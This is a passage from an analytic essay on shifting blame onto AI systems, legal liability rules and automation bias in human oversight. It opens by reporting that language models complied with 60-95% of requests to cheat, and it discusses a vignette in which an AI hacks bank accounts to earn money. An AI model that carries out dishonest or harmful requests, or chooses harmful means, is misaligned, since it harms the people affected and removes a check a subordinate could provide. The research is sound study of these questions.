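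Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The result still matters for blame shifting, because a subordinate who refuses an improper order can keep it from being carried out and may later testify about it.

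These experiments show that delegation can make people more willing to cause a bad outcome, but they don't show whether it protects them from blame, because no forum questioned the participants afterwards. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish either. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors* reports an experiment in which participants played a game where a group stands to lose if its members contribute too little. Those who delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively. In the die game, by contrast, each participant gained individually by cheating.

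### Whether blaming the machine works

Two 2026 studies of how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI system seem to have conflicting results. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a case in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

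*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some customers. The team consisted of a person and either an AI or another person. In the first study, participants imagined being on the team. Those paired with an AI rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, and those paired with a person rated it at 41. In the second study, participants judged someone else on the team, and rated that person's responsibility at around 65 alongside an AI and between 51 and 54 alongside another human.

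Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its user in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who worked with an AI to people who worked with another person. A score of 48 means that participants took more responsibility than people in the other group did, not that they blamed themselves more than the AI.

The two teams also measured responsibility differently. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate each actor on a separate scale, so a participant could blame both heavily or neither. Participants in the bank study used a single slider, so assigning more responsibility to one member meant assigning less to the other.

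The two stories differ most in what participants knew. In the hacking story, it was clear that the AI had chosen the crime and that the user had asked for something harmless. In the bank story, an audit found the team responsible, but nobody could tell which member had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their general beliefs about people and machines.

By changing the story, Carro and Lagnado showed how much blame depends on who chose the means. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, blame for the AI fell to 47 and blame for the user rose to 87. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, blame was about 94 for the person and about 25 for the AI. People blamed a human hacker more than an AI that did the same thing.

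Both teams attribute their results to perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each actor seemed to choose. In the bank study that measured autonomy, participants saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, which weakens the explanation because some may have blamed the human first and then described the human as free to justify the blame.

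If autonomy does matter, blaming the machine should work best when the machine appears to have acted alone. The caseworker in the housing case would struggle to use this excuse, because the system only recommended refusal and a person signed the letter. An office that lets its software send refusals by itself has a better chance. Organisations that reassure the public that a human always makes the final decision contradict themselves if they later say that the machine decided.

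Blaming the company that built the machine may also work better than blaming the machine itself. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected safety testing, participants judged the user less harshly, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A lawyer might therefore help a client by describing each component of a system in detail, without saying anything false.

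Neither study tested an actual excuse. Participants read a neutral description of what happened, whereas a real blame shifter tries to influence which facts the forum hears. The participants were also members of the public reading brief stories online, while a tribunal can ask questions and must apply the law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

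### Settings that favour blame shifting

None of this research measures how often blame shifting occurs in different organisations. But the mechanism suggests it is more likely where people have a strong reason to avoid blame and plausible targets to shift it to.

A long supply chain gives people more parties to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues imagine a bank whose lending team has rejected qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer followed the prescribed steps, the vendor says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit cannot find one decisive act. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue that control and accountability need to match across the developers and users of a system. Control enables people to prevent bad outcomes, and accountability motivates them to do so. When the two don't match, the vendor may be the only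 one able to change the model, while the loan officer, not the vendor, has to answer for it.

Lawsuits give people and companies a reason to shift blame, because admitting fault can be expensive. Carro and Lagnado cite lawsuits by the families of two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The families blame the companies that made the chatbots, but a court could also consider the parents' supervision or the authorities' failure to protect minors. Each additional possible cause gives a defendant someone else to blame, including the family.

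Public agencies that make unpopular decisions have a political reason to shift blame onto an automated system. A school district that dismisses teachers can expect protests, and basing the dismissals on a score makes them look technical. Rubel and colleagues think laundering responsibility in this way may matter even more in public agencies than in companies, because the public has a collective interest in how agencies use their power.

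Military organisations combine a long chain of people and suppliers with secrecy, which limits what any outside forum can learn.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. It reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. By 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, so the cause had not been officially established.

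Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. People involved in it told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They said that the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir, then recommended the site as a target. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly trusted the system's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

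Other officials put more weight on the underlying intelligence. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

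Palantir rejects that expectation. Its spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its findings, so EconoTimes describes this as Petraeus's own assessment. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

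The US government gave no public account for months. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reported on 1 July that the administration was still silent, and 凤凰网 reported that it had not publicly accepted responsibility by 20 September. The Pentagon had opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections in November.

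These accounts fit more than one type of failure. The staff who said they expected Maven to catch old data may have misunderstood what it did, which would point to over-reliance, or they may have adopted the explanation afterwards to protect themselves. Palantir's statement may accurately describe its contract, or it may be an attempt to shift attention to its customer. To tell which explanation is right, a forum would need the contract, records of staff training and of who checked the target, and the power to question the people involved.

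## Legal and organisational rules that stop blame being passed on

People who deliberately shift blame benefit from it, for example by keeping a job or avoiding a legal settlement. In the housing case, the caseworker saw the double entry and blamed the system. Neither training nor a better screen would remove the benefit of doing so. Courts and legislatures can ensure that an excuse brings no benefit, and organisations can make it harder to hide who decided what.

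### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid full price and applied six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

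The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling against a company that tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot said. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

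Air Canada also blamed the customer, because the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline then relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed too because it never submitted them. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

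A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but this one shows that ordinary law can deal with the excuse. Rivers applied the existing rules on negligent misrepresentation without needing a statute about AI. The case was also easy, because a company is clearly responsible for what its own website tells customers. It is harder to say who is responsible when a system does something nobody intended.

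### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

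If the housing applicant could sue the software supplier under this law, the supplier could not argue that its system had acted alone. It could still blame people, by arguing that the employer entered the wages twice, that the office should have opened the file, or that the applicant should have noticed the mistake. The law might not apply to the housing system at all, because it counts a system as AI only if the system infers how to generate its outputs, and the office's software may only compare two figures under a fixed rule.

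The bill may have little practical effect. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, legislative staff called the defence theoretical and wrote that nobody appeared to have used it in California and that it would probably fail. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability and eliminate arguments about foreseeability. The staff answered that the bill did not change the grounds for liability.

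According to the staff analysis from May 2025, the bill contained only a definition and the ban, and was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. The enacted version also lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, which meets much of TechNet's objection but makes the rule less clear. A developer may not argue that the AI acted by itself, but may apparently argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Courts will have to decide how different those arguments are.

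### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, deals with suppliers and customers who blame each other. It replaces the state's earlier AI act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and public benefits.

When someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court divides fault between the system's developer and its deployer (the organisation using it) according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. If a ranking tool sold for hiring marks down older applicants, the developer and the employer using it could both be liable. If the employer had instead used a tool sold for scheduling shifts to choose whom to hire,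 the developer would have a good defence.

The law also generally voids contract clauses that make a developer or its customer cover damages for the other's part in the discrimination, although either party can still buy insurance. Under a separate provision, using an automated system does not excuse anyone from any state or federal legal obligation. This provision is broader than California's ban because it applies to fixed-rule software as well as AI and is not limited to the claim that a machine acted autonomously.

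But the rules on dividing fault apply only to discrimination. An office that refuses an applicant because of duplicate wages has made a mistake but has not discriminated, so the applicant would need some other law to bring a claim. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce its duties to keep records, notify people and offer human review.

### The European Union's liability rules

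The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people whom a defective product injures, even if they cannot prove that it was careless. Several of the rules make it harder to pass blame along:

- A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.
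- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. It may shrink if the injured person was at fault.
- A court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, and those launched before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive's original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

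The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that is not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a lost benefit payment or a discriminatory refusal of credit. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves an agent's losses with the customer, and the directive will not change that because it does not cover purely financial loss. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence.

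A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue on the ground that someone was at fault. It would have lowered the amount of evidence claimants need, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under some conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal became official that October.

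Members of the European Parliament still disagree about whether the EU needs a new AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for one on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, rules for companies do not by themselves help an injured person prove a claim against a company.

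### Where the machine's share of blame goes

A court can refuse to hear the argument that a machine caused the harm, but jurors may still believe it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested what people do with blame they would otherwise have given to an AI system. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and taught them that legal fault requires a lack of care, a causal contribution and a foreseeable harm.

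Each participant judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000. In one story, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business files from a server they shared. In another, an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long extracts for strangers. In the third, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the fourth, a man with kidney disease fasted on a friend's advice while following an AI diet plan.

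Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law uses fault to determine payments, saw a live calculation of who would pay what, and divided the fault once more.

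In the first phase, 190 participants passed the comprehension checks on both stories, and 69 of them (36%) put some blame on the AI. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files because it had not checked with anyone first. Altogether, 97 answers put some blame on the AI.

How often that blame was passed on depends on the baseline. If the company should absorb all of its AI's share, then in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) some of it went to others instead. It went to the victim alone in 23 answers, the user alone in 31, and both in 17. But a juror who scales up everyone's share proportionally to replace the AI's share also raises the victim's share, without singling out the victim. Compared with proportional scaling, the victim or the user received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

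Three participants illustrate the range of answers. In the story of the leaked novel, all three first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean for the victim if the user had no money.

| Participant | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | Victim collects if the company pays only its own share | Victim collects if the company must also cover the user's share |
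|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

A law that only rules out blaming the machine can reduce the blame placed on the company. Once the AI could not bear fault, participant P033 cut the company's share from 40% to 30%. California's ban restricts what defendants may argue, but it does not specify how jurors should reassign the machine's share, and it lets defendants present evidence against the victim. Inside an organisation, the blame could also shift to the overseer who approved the output.

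Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose that negligent deployers and users of generative AI should each be liable for the full compensation, as in the last column of the table. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers that shifted blame to the victim alone. The European directive has the same weakness, because a victim's own fault can still reduce the compensation.

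Courts could block both ways of passing on blame by treating an AI system like an employee. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two together. To do the same for AI, a court would first have to let jurors assign the AI system a share of the fault, which the second phase of the experiment did not allow.

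The last phase gives little sign that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich defendant, which is one worry about making a company pay for others. After participants learned of a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a company pay everything once it bears 51% of the fault, 10 of their 258 answers crossed it. In the comparison group, whose rules had no threshold, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same percentage.

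The figures for moved blame are less certain. No comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still available, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. In the kidnapping and diet stories, the researchers wrote the company as having no part in the harm, so participants may have been right not to blame it. However, about three quarters of the answers that blamed the AI came from the other two stories. The participants all had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and deliberate together.

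### Named managers, early records and protected reporting

An organisation can settle who will answer for a system before anything goes wrong. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can penalise a manager personally when the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

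Regulators have used the regime to penalise a manager whose bank depended on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. The supplier's assurance that it was ready was not a sufficient defence. This one fine shows that regulators can hold such a manager accountable, but not that other managers have become more careful.

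Unless the manager has real control, the organisation has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes an EU code under which developers of general-purpose AI must specify who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. Developers must also give these people staff, money, information and computing power. In the benefits office, whoever owns the matching rule would need the authority to suspend it.

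Records limit what people can claim afterwards, as the mock-juror experiment illustrates on a small scale. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the company would have to pay everything. To justify this, the participant assumed that the company had led the user to think the manuscript was safe, a detail that was not in the story. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. The researchers could see these shifts only because they had the previous answers.

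If caseworkers wrote down their reasons before sending a refusal, a tribunal could make the same comparison. Colorado's law requires deployers to keep records for three years, but the examples it gives are software versions and change logs. These would show which rule the system applied, but not why a person agreed with it.

Colleagues often know what the file leaves out, but they need protection to speak up, including protection from the people at the top of their organisation. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a new employee.

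Recent American laws protect only some of the people who might speak up. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's "No Robo Bosses Act" forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely on an automated system's output, and bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it. The governor has since signed the act, according to *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026). *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes another law, which protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI. Neither law would clearly cover a caseworker who reports that a colleague ignored the payslips.

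### Whether heavy penalties encourage concealment

Harsh penalties can leave the forum knowing less than it would under milder rules, because they can discourage people from keeping records. A caseworker who expects to lose their job over a wrong refusal has a reason to leave the file blank, and a manager who is personally liable has a reason not to ask questions whose answers would have to be recorded.

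Lawmakers can discourage concealment by leaving those who hide evidence worse off than those who disclose it. The European presumption of a defect does this, because a manufacturer that withholds evidence may lose a case it could have won. Rivers's treatment of the missing fare evidence worked in the same way. But such rules help only when a claimant has enough facts to bring a plausible case, so they don't help an applicant who never learns about the duplicate wages.

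Rules can also reward people who look for problems and fix them. In Colorado, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The law that Arnold & Porter describes lets courts count voluntary testing for bias in an employer's favour. The reward for testing gives an employer more reason to look for problems early, because a company in Colorado can wait for the attorney general's notice before correcting a violation.

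American aviation has combined rewards with penalties since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a fine or suspension, but those who broke the rules deliberately cannot. A benefits office could adopt a similar policy. Caseworkers who reported their own wrong refusal before the applicant appealed would face no penalty, while those who knew about the error and blamed the system would face a serious one.

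## Unconscious over-reliance on automated outputs

A caseworker can report a wrong refusal only after noticing the error. In the housing case, a caseworker who trusted the system's income figure and never opened the payslips would not know there was an error to report, and would tell the tribunal in good faith that the refusal followed a proper check.

Over-reliance means following an automated output when the evidence available to the overseer shows that it is wrong. Automation bias is one explanation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as typically unintentional and distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a feeling. A caseworker may have little trust in the system, for example, and still follow it because the queue is long.

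### From the output to the signature

The caseworker usually sees the system's recommendation before forming a view on whether the applicant qualifies. Because an answer is already available, the caseworker pays less attention to the rest of the file. They may leave the payslips unopened and miss that a wage was entered twice. Or they may see the duplicate and discount it, perhaps assuming it is a bonus that the system has taken into account. Either way, the caseworker signs the refusal letter and later remembers the decision as their own judgement.

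This refusal is a commission error, in which someone follows a wrong output despite available information that contradicts it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the system might overlook an applicant's second job, and the caseworker might approve the claim without looking further. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards, because there is no warning or refusal to question, and people who receive money by mistake seldom appeal.

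The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that older forms of automation led people to make both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks. It also reports evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. But the effect's size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to a particular workplace.

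### Skitka's flight experiment

Much of the early evidence comes from psychologists who worked with NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report on five of their studies, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

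Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive for another six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
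| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 directives followed | Received no directives |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

Students without the aid hardly ever missed the six events that the aid left out, so these events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of them. They also followed almost two thirds of the aid's wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

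Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did twice as much damage as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

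Students on average estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, well below the true figure, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors well. Their sense of responsibility may have mattered more. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although they answered that question after the flights and may have been explaining their own performance. The participants were also students earning course credit, and no lives were at stake.

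A further study in Skitka's report looked at why people follow wrong directives. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The researchers told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and varied these figures between questions. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and on average showed no preference for the computer.

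Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted the readings. This is plausible, since the joystick task demanded constant attention. But the simulated flight made discounting unlikely, because people saw the contrary evidence along with a figure for how far to trust it, whereas payslips in a benefits file come with no such figure.

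### Wrong and missing prompts in mammography

Radiologists have to look at a mammogram to grade it, so studies of mammography can show what happens when people can see the evidence that contradicts an automated output. The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 27 radiologists in the experiment graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

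Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The images were available to them, so failing to look at the evidence cannot fully explain the errors. Some of the radiologists probably saw the evidence and gave it too little weight.

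Researchers have also found omission errors in breast screening. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

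Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, and none of the readings affected a patient. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which used a real system in routine screening, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. The experiments show that radiologists can follow a wrong prompt or overlook what the AI missed, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The Swedish trial suggests that AI support can raise detection overall.

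### Experts who think the decision was theirs

People cannot report an influence they did not notice, so researchers have to compare what people say influenced them with what did. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed the altered prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

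A recent trial found something similar with an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 professional analysts to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for about an hour to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

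Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to make four technical choices, such as which measure of productivity to use. Each choice was between two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

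This is evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that it led them into error, because neither option was wrong. The analysts may also have been aware of its influence even though they didn't mention the agent, since people convinced by a good argument normally give the argument as their reason without saying who made it first. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that the analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes registration a weaker safeguard than usual.

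The result is still a problem for a forum. If the benefits office's system supplied written reasons, a caseworker could sincerely repeat them to the tribunal. The tribunal would hear a fluent justification and could not tell that the caseworker had never weighed the alternative.

### Automation bias or ordinary bad advice

Researchers agree that wrong advice from a machine can mislead a professional, but they disagree about whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine.

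The argument has centred on a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

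Three blinded physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group given suggestions with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group also named the right diagnosis as their top choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group may never have read the wrong advice, and the effect on those who did may have been larger.

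ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The more important limit is that all of the physicians had taken the training course. The trial shows that they were still vulnerable afterwards, but as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course had made them less vulnerable.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that trials like this one show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a physician, and nobody calls that automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong and unaltered advice from ChatGPT. Both groups had the same source, so the difference between them can only be due to the content.

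To settle the question, a trial would need a group that received the same errors in the same words but believed they came from a human colleague. If those physicians caught more of the errors, then believing that the advice came from a machine would be part of the problem. If they did equally badly, the objection would hold. A group given no advice would also help by showing how many physicians reach the wrong diagnosis on their own.

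Both kinds of control group provide some evidence. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, which supports the objection.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 voice consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors never saw them.

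When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error 55.8% of the time. When they could not see the suggestion, they made the same error 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled both them and the software. Without this comparison, the 55.8% figure would suggest far more over-reliance than the study found. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect of seeing the suggestion could be anywhere from a slight reduction in matching errors to a 37-point increase. The assistant also made the doctors more accurate overall. The study lists the company that makes the assistant as one of its affiliations, though the researchers published their data and code.

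The objection is therefore a good reason to question the name "automation bias", but a weaker reason to dismiss the worry behind it. An organisation appoints an overseer to catch wrong outputs, and an overseer who adopts them has failed at that task, even if the same advice from a colleague would also have misled them.

### When it makes sense to defer

An overseer who follows a wrong output has not always made a mistake, because checking takes time and overriding a correct output also does harm. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians reasoned about difficult cases no better with GPT-4 than without it (median scores of 76% and 74%), although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

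A sensible overseer compares the expected cost of accepting an output with the expected cost of overriding it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, given what the overseer sees. Let *W* be the cost of accepting a wrong output and *R* the cost of overriding a right one. The overseer should accept the output unless

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *R*.

Suppose that 5% of the benefits system's refusals are wrong. Each wrong refusal that a caseworker accepts costs €2,000, mostly in rent arrears and the appeal. Each correct refusal that a caseworker overrides costs €500, because the office pays out money and recovers only part of it. For a caseworker who has seen only the recommendation, accepting it is the better choice, because the expected cost is €100 (0.05 × €2,000), compared with €475 for overriding it (0.95 × €500).

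Then the caseworker opens the file and finds the same wage entered twice. Suppose 60% of wrong refusals contain a duplicate, but only 2% of correct ones do. Out of 1,000 refusals, 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 correct ones then contain a duplicate. So 30 of the 49 refusals with a duplicate are wrong, which raises *p* from 5% to 61%. Accepting the recommendation now has an expected cost of about €1,224, compared with about €194 for overriding it, so a caseworker who still signs the refusal is over-relying on the system.

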